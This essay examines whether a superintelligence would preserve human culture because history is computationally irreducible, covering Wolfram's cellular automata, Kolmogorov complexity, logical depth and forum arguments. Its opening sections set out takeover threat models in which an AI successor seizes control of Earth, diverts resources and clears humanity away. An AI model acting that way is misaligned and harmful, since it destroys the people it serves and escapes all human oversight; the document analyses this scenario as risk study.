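# Human culture as irreplaceable information: would a superintelligence have reason to preserve it?

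## The argument and its premises

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that it would have a reason to preserve human culture even if it cared nothing for human welfare. They hold that human history came from a process with no computational shortcut, so an agent that destroyed the information it produced could not recover it without extensive computation.

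The argument answers the worry that an AI could endanger people out of indifference, without hating them. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain this danger in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with AI that matches or exceeds humans across many domains. Extra resources help with nearly any goal, and humans occupy a planet full of them. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), those who expect the worst think that a superintelligence outside human control would eventually divert resources away from human use. Such an AI would be a successor, meaning an AI or a civilisation of AIs that takes over from humanity the power to decide what happens on Earth. People can protect their own culture while they still hold that power. It is an open question what a successor with no affection for humans would lose by clearing them away.

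A better-known argument for preserving humanity is that a superintelligence would otherwise lose a trading partner. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt this, citing an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which a horse was worth employing, but once internal combustion engines could do the same work, that wage no longer covered its feed. The argument from information depends on human history having no such substitute.

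### Three senses of preservation

"Preserving humanity" can mean very different things, and much of the dispute turns on which one a writer has in mind.

Archive preservation means keeping a static record, such as texts, recordings, genomes and perhaps brain scans. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the hope that AI-led missions could place human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule in case humanity on Earth ended. Simulation preservation means running copies of people or societies on a computer. Living preservation means keeping actual people and their continuing culture.

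A successor could do the first or the second and still kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, makes this point in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI that cared about its own history might store human brains, keep a digital file of how our atoms used to be arranged, or occasionally run emulations of humans in a controlled setting. MIRI regards these endings as mostly unhappy.

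### The argument in five premises

A process is computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes about as much computation as running it step by step. Weather and certain cellular automata (grids of cells that update by a fixed rule) are common examples.

With that idea in hand, the full argument for living preservation runs as follows:

- P1. Human history is the product of a computationally irreducible process.
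- P2. So no agent, however intelligent, can obtain the results of that history more cheaply than the process itself did.
- P3. Nothing else available to a superintelligence would serve it as well as those results.
- P4. A superintelligence has reason to want the results, at more than the cost of keeping them.
- P5. Keeping the results requires keeping humanity and its culture going.
- Conclusion. A superintelligence would preserve humanity.

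"Results" here means everything history has produced, including languages, books, music, laws, skills and memories. P1 and P2 are claims about computation. The other three premises concern usefulness, motive and the means of storage, so no theorem about computation could establish them.

The argument doesn't show that preserving the results of history would take fewer resources than recomputing them. Let *R* be the resources needed for a rerun, which means computing history again from its starting state to recover its outcome, and let *K* be the resources the successor would use or give up to keep the results. P2 implies that *R* can't be much less than the computation that history itself took. But the successor has a reason to keep the results only if *K* is smaller than *R*, and P2 puts no limit on *K*. If keeping the results means leaving a whole planet to its inhabitants indefinitely,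 *K* is large and keeps growing. Even if a rerun took an enormous amount of computation, a successor with enough computing power might give up less by running it than by sparing the Earth. So a defender of the argument needs a stronger premise than P2, for instance that no machine anyone could build would be able to do a rerun.

P3 rules out substitutes, meaning different objects that serve a given purpose as well as the original. Together, P3 and P4 require humanity to be the best way for the AI to satisfy some preference it actually has, a condition MIRI describes in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*. Being useful or interesting would not be enough if something else did the job better with the same matter and energy. MIRI thinks humans fail this test for almost any preference. For example, a superintelligence that needed diverse perspectives could design a range of AI minds that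 were more varied than humans and took fewer resources to run.

The strength of P5 depends on whether the results in question lie in the past or the future. If the successor wants what human culture has already made, P5 looks weak, because books can outlast their authors and be copied. It looks less weak for things that nobody has written down, such as a craftsman's know-how. If the successor wants whatever human culture will do next, irreducibility lends P5 real support, because those results don't exist yet and, if P1 is true, somebody has to run the process to get them. But a simulation would also run the process, so a defender of living preservation has to explain why a simulation would not be enough.

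A reader can reject most of these premises and still accept that a successor would keep something. The weaker the conclusion, the less it needs:

| What the successor keeps | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| An archive | The results are worth more to it than the cost of storage, and recomputing or replacing them would cost more than storing them. |
| A simulation | The results are worth the cost of running copies, and a static record would leave out something that the successor wants. |
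| Living people | The results are worth the cost of sparing people and what they need to live, no substitute serves as well, and neither a record nor a simulation would do. |

The first row doesn't depend on P5 or P1. Even if history were perfectly reducible, recomputing it could take more resources than storing a copy. This makes the archive conclusion much easier to defend, but it also means that a good case for the archive lends little support to the claim that anyone would survive.

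### Where the argument comes from

The argument appears mostly in essays and forum posts. Its central idea, computational irreducibility, comes from the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram. He has written about what irreducibility means for history, without concluding that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve human culture.

Near the end of *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram considers what science can say about the human condition. He starts from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations of equivalent sophistication. He thinks it follows that no abstract description will ever set humans apart from other systems in nature, which leaves only the specific details of humans and their past. He writes that irreducibility is "in effect what allows history to be significant",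 since it implies that a system's evolution can achieve something that no shortcut would. In a 2005 interview with the newspaper Clarín, reprinted in his *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, he said he found it "a bit ennobling" that our history "can't just be compressed" and that nobody can predict its outcome without living it.

Neither passage is about what an AI would do. Wolfram later wrote at length about AI and human history in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), but according to his publisher's description of the 2026 e-book edition, the book is about how humans will evolve rather than whether AI will replace them.

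Wolfram's principle is also difficult to use as a reason to protect humanity. A few pages before his remark about history, he puts the human brain, a turbulent fluid and a cellular automaton on the same level of computational sophistication. If he is right, irreducibility is everywhere, and a successor that valued it for its own sake could find it in any turbulent fluid. Any reason to single out human history therefore has to come from P3 and P4.

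The step from irreplaceability to AI behaviour appears in a 2012 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. One of the two people then writing the survey on catastrophic risk posted *Wanted: "The AIs Will Need Humans" Arguments*. He had a heading, "They Will Need Us", but very few sources to put under it. One was Samuel Butler's 1863 claim that machines will need people to help them reproduce. He already had enough citations for the argument from trade, so he asked instead for reasons to think that destroying humans would mean losing something "essentially irreplaceable".

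One reader replied that a broad range of superintelligences would preserve their history and run historical simulations, because studying their own origins would help them understand aliens they might one day meet. The same reader later called history "valuable, and irreplaceable if lost", and thought that early wars might conceivably destroy it before anyone had backed it up. But this gives no reason to keep people alive once the backup exists. Another commenter thought that an AI with a whole solar system to draw on could use a small share of its resources to store a large part of humanity, or failing that, close scans of people and plans for rebuilding them. A third passed on the novelist Vernor Vinge's suggestion that keeping humans around is a kind of backup system, because they would build their way back to superintelligence if all the machines disappeared. That would require more than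 a record. The published survey has no section called "They Will Need Us" among its reasons for doing nothing.

Two later forum essays give the argument at length. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* predates the release of GPT-5, judging by a comment beneath it. Its writer labels it speculative, asks for criticism, and had not seen the argument made in detail elsewhere. The writer starts from the idea that learning is compression, meaning that to understand the world is to hold its patterns in a shorter form. Better compression helps with any goal, so every superintelligence would seek it. To improve its compression, a superintelligence would need complexity to learn from, which the writer divides into two kinds. An AI learns nothing new about the world from simulated complexity, such as a chess program playing against itself, because it is only working out what it already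 knows. Complexity that nobody has simulated is scarce, because space is mostly empty and stars are comparatively simple. Human civilisation and the rest of life on Earth are the largest known source of it, so destroying them would destroy training data. The writer concludes that a superintelligence secure in its own survival would observe Earth and interfere as little as possible, to avoid contaminating what it observed.

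The essayist's evidence is that people sterilise Mars probes and shield the Nicobar islanders from outside contact, and that the environmental movement has grown along with technology. These cases show that some humans value undisturbed complexity, but they are weak evidence about an AI with other origins. The essayist accepts that someone would have to test AI models for such a preference.

The essay's dismissal of simulation is also hard to reconcile with P1. If a process is irreducible, an agent that knows all its rules must still run it to learn the outcome, so working out the consequences of what it already knows can be very informative. The essay's claim is easier to defend if it means only that a simulation cannot expose errors in the model behind it, whereas observation can. But that would be true even if human history were easy to compute. One commenter questioned P3 instead, asking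 how likely it is that, of all the ways to arrange molecules to generate surprises worth learning from, a flourishing society of happy humans is the very best.

The other essay, Tom Dekan's *AI Needs Us?*, comes closest to stating all five premises. Dekan assumes a superintelligence that wants to maximise its knowledge. He argues that any model it builds of humanity will be a map, and that only humanity itself is the territory. He cites Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, to suggest that a human life may have no complete description shorter than itself. He also cites Wolfram for the claim that human society must run its course before anyone can know what it will do. His example from chaos theory, based on calculations by the physicist Michael Berry, is that predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision requires accounting for the gravitational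 pull of a person standing beside the table. Dekan treats all of this as one obstacle, but a long description, slow computation and sensitivity to tiny disturbances can each occur without the others.

Dekan also borrows the "simming problem" from the novelist Iain M. Banks. A simulation of people detailed enough to be accurate might contain conscious beings, and switching it off would then kill them. This concern would restrain an AI with scruples but not a successor indifferent to human welfare, so it can't support P5 in the case that matters most.

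Dekan anticipates the objection that a rough model of humanity would be good enough. He accepts this for routine purposes but argues that a small innovation or cultural shift could make the model inaccurate. The strongest objection came from a commenter, who pointed out that the only way to know more digits of pi is to keep computing them. By Dekan's reasoning, an AI bent on learning should therefore build ever larger computers to do so, using human atoms if necessary. Dekan replied that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex phenomena, and that humanity is more complex than pi. That may be so, but the argument then depends entirely on that preference and no longer on irreducibility, which pi and humanity were supposed to share.

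The closest statement of the argument in academic writing is Van Belle's *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), a paper accepted for the AGI 2026 conference. Other recent papers use some of the same ideas to reach different conclusions. In *The human biological advantage over AI* (2024), Stewart stresses that the human nervous system is the product of more than three billion years of evolution and holds that nobody can manufacture or simulate one. He concludes that humans should lead, but does not predict that an AI would spare them. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen also appeals to a limit on computation, the impossibility of evaluating every option in an open world. He uses it to argue that language models will not pursue the kind of goals that would set them against humanity.

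Van Belle proposes eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold. One, which he calls the insurance or uncertainty principle, is that such a being would guard historical species because it would realise that certain qualities could be lost. He gives this principle a high level of confidence, while acknowledging that no empirical evidence supports any of the eight. He also assumes that the being has moral beliefs, which makes preservation easier to argue for than if it were indifferent. His case rests on embodied experience, such as enjoying a meal or having one's heart broken, which superintelligences might be unable to reproduce because they lack a biological body. He allows that they may produce art and philosophy far beyond human capability. If embodied experience is the irreplaceable part of human culture, keeping a library of human works would not preserve it.

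## Computational irreducibility: what it says and how much is proved

P1 and P2, the two premises about computation, use an idea that Wolfram developed by studying cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule for working out the next row. A cell's new colour depends only on its present colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings and a rule gives an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. A rule's number is its eight outcomes read as a binary number.

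Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Under Rule 30, a cell turns black in two cases: if its left neighbour was black while the cell itself and its right neighbour were both white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. From a single black cell, the first few rows look like this:

```
step    Rule 90      Rule 30
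 0     ....#....    ....#....
 1     ...#.#...    ...###...
 2     ..#...#..    ..##..#..
 3     .#.#.#.#.    .##.####.
 4     #.......#    ##..#...#
```

Rule 90 draws Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it, with the odd numbers black and the even numbers white. So after *t* steps, the cell at offset *x* from the centre is the binomial coefficient C(*t*, *k*) modulo 2, where *k* = (*t* + *x*)/2. (If *t* + *x* is odd, the cell is white.) Édouard Lucas proved in the nineteenth century that C(*t*, *k*) is odd exactly when *t* has a 1 in every binary position where *k* has a 1, which makes the formula very quick to use.

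At step *t* = 1,000,000, which is 11110100001001000000 in binary, the cell 999,872 places to the left of the centre has *k* = 64, or 1000000 in binary. The only 1 in *k* lines up with a 1 in *t*, so the cell is black. We can find the colour of any cell in this row of two million with about 20 comparisons of binary digits, without computing the 999,999 rows in between. The shortcut also works for other starting rows, because the pattern from several black cells is the sum, modulo 2, of the patterns from each one.

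Nobody knows a comparable formula for Rule 30. The direct method takes about *n*² cell updates to find the value of the centre cell after *n* steps, as Wolfram explains in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019). For step 1,000,000 that is about 10¹² updates, whereas Rule 90 needs 20 comparisons. A computer that made a billion updates a second would finish in about 17 minutes. So a process with no known shortcut can be feasible to compute, depending on its length and the computing power available.

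Algebraically, the two rules differ very little. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the left, centre and right cells, with black as 1 and white as 0, then Rule 90 computes *p* + *r* modulo 2, and Rule 30 computes *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* modulo 2. Without the product *qr*, Rule 30 would be Rule 150, whose behaviour ordinary algebra can describe completely. Wolfram attributes all of Rule 30's complexity to that term.

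### Wolfram's claim

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, argued that processes without shortcuts are common in nature. A shortcut is a shorter calculation that gives the same answer as following a system step by step, and much of physics consists of finding them. Wolfram reasoned that a shortcut requires a more sophisticated computation than the system itself performs. He expected that no physical system can compute more than a universal computer, which can run any program. If so, a system that can act as a universal computer has no general shortcut, and the only general way to learn what it will do is to simulate it or watch it. He thought that reducible systems, those with shortcuts, might be "the exception rather than the rule".

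The Principle of Computational Equivalence extends this reasoning to almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple. Wolfram holds that these systems are all equally sophisticated in their computations, and that no system is more so. If he is right, a superintelligence would be no more sophisticated, in this sense, than the societies it was trying to predict.

The principle is a hypothesis. Nobody could prove it as it stands, because "not obviously simple" has no formal definition, and the evidence for it consists of examples. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, another of the 256 elementary rules, is universal. In 2007 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether a certain very small Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) is universal, and within months someone proved that it is. He suspects that Rule 30 is universal too, but he knows of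 no promising way to prove it. On the Wolfram Science website, he writes that he also suspects human trains of thought are often irreducible.

Even if the principle is true, two universal computers can run the same programs at speeds that differ by a factor of a billion. P2 would therefore still allow a successor with fast enough hardware to rerun a thousand years of history in an afternoon.

### A formal definition

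According to the informal definition, a process is irreducible if the only way to reach step *n* is to go through every earlier step. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, show that this is too strict. Suppose a program computes a slightly altered version of every state and corrects only the last one. It never passes through the original states, but it saves no work, so it shouldn't count as a shortcut. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) raises the same objection to Wolfram's first wording.

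Zwirn and Delahaye's solution is to allow detours that stay close to the original path. Their definition has three parts:

1. Let *T*(*n*) be the number of steps that the fastest full simulation needs to reach state *n*, where a full simulation writes out every earlier state on the way.
2. A program approximates the simulation if, on its way to state *n*, it writes down data from which one fixed procedure can reconstruct each earlier state at very little cost. The cost of reconstructing a state must become negligible next to *T*(*n*)/*n*, the average cost of one step of the simulation, as *n* grows.
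3. The process is irreducible if every program that gives the right answer for all *n* approximates the simulation.

For Rule 30, *T*(*n*) is about *n*², so one step takes about *n* operations on average. At *n* = 1,000,000, reconstructing a state should take far fewer than a million operations.

Zwirn and Delahaye use this definition to prove that if a process is irreducible, no program can be faster than the fastest simulation by more than a constant factor, which the informal definition only suggested. Suppose some program did better. Because it approximates the simulation, a programmer can modify it to reconstruct and write out each state as it goes, with negligible extra computation. The modified program is a full simulation that runs about as fast as the original, so the original can't be much faster than the fastest simulation.

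They also considered definitions based on Kolmogorov complexity and on logical depth, the time needed to compute an object from a near-shortest description of it. They rejected both, partly because a process that can only output 0 or 1 might still be irreducible, though a single digit can be neither complex nor deep.

The words "for all *n*" in the third part make P1 harder to state than it looks. The definition applies to endless sequences, but human history so far is a single finite outcome, and Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for any single finite answer is one that simply prints it. A defender of P1 would have to mean something broader, such as that no general method for working out how worlds like ours develop takes much less computation than simulating them. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), which refines the formal definition, cites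 work by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that irreducibility also depends on how one represents a problem. For example, history might be irreducible when described atom by atom but not when described in terms of populations and prices.

### What mathematicians have proved

The best support for Wolfram's general idea is the time hierarchy theorem, according to which programs can solve more problems when given more computing time. For instance, some problems are solvable in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input. The proof uses a problem that every faster program gets wrong. The input is the code of a program, and the correct answer is the opposite of what that program outputs on its own code within the time limit.

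Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a small factor across all the programs it might run. So even a superintelligence would have no general-purpose shortcut. But we can infer little from the theorem about a given natural process, because the problems in its proof are constructed only to rule out faster programs.

There are stronger results for Rule 110. Cook proved that it can run any program, but possibly with an enormous slowdown, and in 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed most of that slowdown. Their result, together with the time hierarchy theorem, rules out the kind of shortcut that Rule 90 has. No method can predict Rule 110 from every starting row with an amount of work that grows only as a fixed power of the row's length and of the number of digits in *t*. Such a method would compress exponentially long computations into polynomial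 time, which the theorem makes impossible.

Neary and Woods also proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. NC is the class of problems that many processors working together can solve much faster, in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the logarithm of that length. A P-complete problem belongs to NC only if every problem in P does. Most computer scientists expect that P differs from NC, though nobody has proved it. With enough processors, a computer could update a whole row of an automaton at once, but it would still need a million rounds to reach step 1,000,000. If P does differ from NC, then no realistic number of processors could in general reduce those million rounds to a few hundred for Rule 110.

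There is no proof of irreducibility for most individual systems. Zwirn and Delahaye list several candidates, including Rule 30, Rule 110 and the sequence of prime numbers, for which proving irreducibility under their definition remained an open problem.

### Rule 30 and the AI proofs of 2026

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column:

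- Does it ever start to repeat?
- Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
- Does finding the *n*th cell take an amount of work at least proportional to *n*?

The first billion cells don't become periodic, and 500,025,038 of them are black. Wolfram found no departure from randomness using statistical tests and no shortcut using neural networks. All three problems were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about attempts to solve the first problem.

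The third question comes closest to irreducibility, but even if the answer is yes, a much faster method could exist. At step 1,000,000, it could take about a million operations instead of 10¹². Wolfram doesn't doubt that some method takes less than *n*² effort.

Proving a process irreducible means showing that every possible program for it needs at least a certain amount of work. In 2019 Wolfram called nearly all the explicit results of this kind weak. Most showed little more than that a program needs time to read its input. In late 2026 AI systems proved much stronger ones. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which included an algorithm for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 operations. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, called the manuscripts more progress than the previous three decades combined, if the proofs held up. In November OpenAI proved that no algorithm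 can improve on the exponent 2.25. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. He also describes a proof of the exact growth rate of the work needed for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing.

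These results don't carry over to Rule 30, because they concern restricted kinds of computation. The same is true of VP ≠ VNP, which OpenAI and Anthropic each proved in November. It means that the permanent, a function of a matrix, has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. A program for Rule 30 can use any operation on bits, which makes limits much harder to prove. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow explains that the proof supplies no technique for separating traditional complexity classes such as P and NC. He thought P versus NP was still far out of reach, but Aaronson wrote a day later that he now felt a proof was not far away. Even that proof would not obviously settle Rule 30. Wolfram sees no direct relation between the two problems, since running an automaton forward is already in P.

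Another result from the same autumn shows that it is unsafe to infer irreducibility from a long failure to find a shortcut. Since 1999 many computer scientists had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the work needed to find true-or-false values satisfying a long list of simple conditions grows exponentially with the number of variables. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models proved it false in October. Anthropic's models did so independently. But *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reported that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no one could use this shortcut to recompute anything.

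The digits of pi are an older example. Wolfram recalls that until the 1990s people assumed that finding the *n*th digit meant computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to skip them, although the work still grows at least in proportion to *n*. So the commenter who told Dekan that the only way to know more digits of pi is to keep computing them was right that later digits take more work, but wrong that finding them requires computing all the earlier ones.

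### Shortcuts inside irreducible systems

A process can be irreducible as a whole and still have parts that are easy to predict. Wolfram calls these parts "pockets of reducibility". He allowed for them at the end of the 1985 paper, where he noted that some questions about irreducible systems may have simpler answers.

Rule 30 has such a pocket along its right edge. Every diagonal parallel to the edge repeats with a period that is a power of 2, although the pattern there looks disordered. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) proves that regular nested patterns appear in a whole family of automata that includes Rule 30. Once somebody has computed a diagonal through one full period, a single division gives its colour at any later row. But the periods soon become very long. The 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. The regularity doesn't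 extend to the centre column, which the prizes are about and whose cell in row 1,000,000 lies a million diagonals in.

The starting state matters as well as the rule. From a single black cell, Rule 110 behaves irregularly for about 2,800 steps and then settles into a repetitive pattern that is easy to extend, even though the rule is universal. Hashlife, an algorithm Bill Gosper published in 1984, exploits this kind of regularity in automata such as the Game of Life, which runs on a two-dimensional grid. It stores the future of each small block of cells and combines these into the futures of larger blocks. Each doubling of the block size doubles the number of steps it can skip. Hashlife can jump billions of steps ahead in a regular pattern because the same blocks keep recurring, but the stored results are of little use in a disordered pattern, where almost every block is new.

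Coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few large-scale features and dropping the fine detail, can produce shortcuts even where the fine detail has none. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks of *N* and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. They then looked for a simpler rule for which one step on the coarse cells gave exactly the same result as running the original automaton for *N* steps and then coarse-graining. They found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including Rule 110. Their search found none for the other 16, which include Rule 30.

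Their example of Rule 146 shows both the power and the weakness of the method. Under this rule a cell turns black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. The resulting pattern looks chaotic. The coarse description groups the cells in threes and counts a block as black only if all three cells are black. Three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row, so a solid black stretch of three or more cells loses one cell at each end at every step. We can therefore predict without a simulation that a stretch of 1,001 cells will shrink to a single cell after 500 steps. But the coarse description leaves out everything else in the row. A random starting row has few long black stretches, so the coarse rule soon makes the correct but almost useless prediction that every block is white.

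So it matters for P2 which results a successor wants. If it only needed to know how large human populations tend to grow, a coarse model might be enough, despite irreducibility at the level of individual people. But a coarse model would drop fine detail such as the exact words of a novel. The mathematics doesn't guarantee either that the features somebody cares about will be predictable or that they won't.

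### Chaos and undecidability

Both of these are easy to mistake for irreducibility, since each can make a system unpredictable.

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow quickly. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. In binary, each step moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. If two numbers share only their first 50 digits, all the shared digits are gone after 50 steps, so a small error in measuring the starting number eventually ruins any forecast. Yet the process is completely reducible, because the state after a million steps is just the starting number's digits from the 1,000,001st onwards, and anyone who has those digits can read off the answer. When Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, the starting state is known exactly and the only difficulty is the computation.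 A successor could overcome that difficulty with more hardware, but no amount of hardware would supply digits that nobody had measured.

A question is undecidable if no procedure can answer every instance of it, even with unlimited time. One of Wolfram's examples is whether a pattern in a universal automaton will grow forever or eventually die out. Running the automaton for a billion steps shows whether the pattern has died by then. If it hasn't, it may still die later, and there is no general limit on how long one would have to wait. Finding the millionth cell of Rule 30's centre column may take a lot of computation, but it is decidable, because the simulation is certain to finish. Any rerun of history that stopped at the present day would also be certain to finish, so undecidability of this kind would not prevent a successor from computing history again.

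## Hard to compute, hard to compress and impossible to recover: three different properties

A superintelligence that had destroyed human culture might be unable to recover it because the computation would take too long. It might also lack information that no amount of computing could supply. Writers on the subject often treat these as one difficulty. Dekan's *AI Needs Us?* combines both with a third, the length of a complete description, into a single "information theory wall".

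### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a program a few words long can print it. The choice of programming language hardly matters, because switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

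The shortest program that prints a typical record of a million coin flips is about as long as the record itself. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 20 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string.

This is a fact about strings in general, and it is much harder to say anything about a particular one. Finding a short program that produces a string sets an upper limit on the string's complexity, but no procedure can find the shortest program for every string. A library that today's software can't compress any further may still have a much shorter description that nobody has found.

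Dekan infers from the possible incompressibility of a human life that an AI would need to recreate "every atom, every neuron". This doesn't follow, because high complexity only sets a minimum on storage. A million coin flips fit into 125 kilobytes, and a computer can copy them perfectly in an instant. Even if human history were completely incompressible, a successor with enough storage could keep a record of it without keeping any people. (When Wolfram said that our history "can't just be compressed", he meant that there is no quicker way to its outcome, which is a point about time.)

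### Logical depth

A sequence of coin flips has the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity for its length, but it is not organised. The physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth in 1988 to measure organisation, which Kolmogorov complexity does not capture. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) explains that organised objects in nature contain evidence of a long history. Logical depth measures that history by the time a computer would need to produce the object from a near-shortest description.

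The description must be near-shortest because every object has a quick program that simply prints it. In Bennett's exact definition, an object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than *d* steps can be compressed by at least *s* bits. He treats each program as a hypothesis about how the object arose, and its redundant bits as ad hoc assumptions. Accepting a hypothesis with 20 redundant bits is like accepting that somebody guessed 20 coin flips in a row, which happens about once in a million attempts.

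*Organized Complexity* (Delahaye and Vidal, 2016) gives the example of a walker in a forest who finds a million binary digits of pi carved into a tree. Chance could produce any particular sequence of that length, but only with a probability of 2^−1,000,000. It is far more plausible that somebody ran a short program for pi and carved the output.

Rule 30 illustrates the definition. After a billion steps from a single black cell, the row is about two billion cells wide. A program that contains the row and prints it needs about two billion bits and two billion steps. A program of perhaps a few hundred bits can output the same row by running the rule, so nearly all of the printing program is redundant. But the short program takes about 10¹⁸ steps. If every much faster program is also highly redundant, the row is about 10¹⁸-deep. Two billion coin flips are shallow because the program that prints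 them is fast and has almost no redundancy. Two billion zeros are also shallow because a short program can print them in about two billion steps.

Depth is a property of a finished object, while irreducibility is a property of a process. This difference helps a defender of P1, the premise that human history is the product of an irreducible process. Irreducibility is hard to define for a single finite outcome because a program can simply print that outcome. Depth counts the length of the printing program against it, so we can meaningfully ask whether a record of human history is deep. A deep record would still not prove that the process was irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that depth allows a different program for each state, whereas a process is irreducible only if no single program can compute all its states quickly.

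The record's depth would be hard to determine. Antunes and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Computer Science* that slight changes in the significance parameter can drastically change an object's depth, so the depth of history may not be a single number. There is also no general way to calculate depth. According to Bennett, a large enough computation could prove that an object is deep, but nobody can prove that one is shallow.

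Bennett also proved the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. The reasoning for the deterministic case is short:

1. Suppose *x* is shallow, so that some quick program *p* outputs it with little redundancy.
2. Suppose a quick program *q* turns *x* into *y*. Running *p* and then *q* is a quick way to output *y*.
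3. The combined program can't have much more redundancy than *p* had, except for about the length of *q*. Otherwise, its compressed form would give a shorter description of *p* than *p* allows.
4. So if *q* is short, *y* is shallow as well.

*Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof of the law for infinite sequences than earlier ones.

The slow growth law supports something close to P2, the premise that nobody can obtain the results of history with less work than history took. If those results are deep, no short and quick program could produce them from shallow materials. But the law restricts only production from scratch. Bennett compares a flask of sterile nutrient with the same flask after somebody adds a single bacterium. The sterile flask will almost certainly not become a bacterial culture in a short time, but the other will, because the bacterium already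 carries the results of a very long evolution and only has to copy them. Similarly, a successor with one copy of a library could quickly make a million more. If it wanted the contents, the law would give it a good reason to protect the last copy, but no reason to protect the people who wrote the books.

### The price of a rerun and the loss of a starting state

The table compares five objects. The entries in the third column apply if someone has the description in the second, and those in the last column apply if every copy and trace of the object is gone.

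| Object | Length of a near-shortest description | Time to compute the object from it | Could anyone recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | A few words | About a million steps | Yes, at almost no cost |
| A million coin flips | About a million bits | About a million steps, to print them | No |
| A million digits of pi | A short program | About a second on a laptop | Yes, at almost no cost |
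| Rule 30 after a billion steps from one black cell | A short program | About 10¹⁸ cell updates by the direct method | Yes, for the price of a rerun |
| A record of human history | Unknown, probably very long | Unknown | Only with the starting state and enough computing power for a rerun |

Computing the Rule 30 row at a billion updates a second would take about 32 years. A million machines sharing the work perfectly would need about 17 minutes. The coin flips took far less effort to produce, but no number of machines could recover them.

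How long a complete description of human history must be depends partly on physics. If the accidents of history were truly random, the description has to list how they turned out, but if they only looked random, a short program might generate them. Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in the Earth's history with deterministic output that only looks random. The living things in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but he expects them to be about as logically deep as the real ones.

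Suppose someone fills a row with a million coin flips, runs Rule 90 on it for a thousand steps, and then destroys all the rows. Rule 90 has a shortcut, so anyone with the first row could quickly compute the last one, but without the first row the shortcut is useless. Running Rule 30 instead would make the loss no worse, even if Rule 30 is irreducible and has no shortcut at all. An AI that could somehow try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible starting rows would generate the right answer along with all the wrong ones, but it couldn't tell which was right. If half of the original flips survived, 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates would remain.

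If the starting state is known, irreducibility only affects how much computation it takes to rerun the process. If nobody has the starting state and no copy or sufficient trace of the result survives, the result can't be recovered, whether or not the process was irreducible.

P2 was too weak because a successor with enough computing power might prefer rerunning history to sparing the Earth. A rerun would be impossible if history's starting state were lost. A defender of the argument would then no longer need to claim irreducibility, because human culture would be irrecoverable even if the laws governing it were as simple to apply as Rule 90. Whether the starting state is lost is a question about the physical world that no theorem about computation can settle.

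### Does the argument prove too much?

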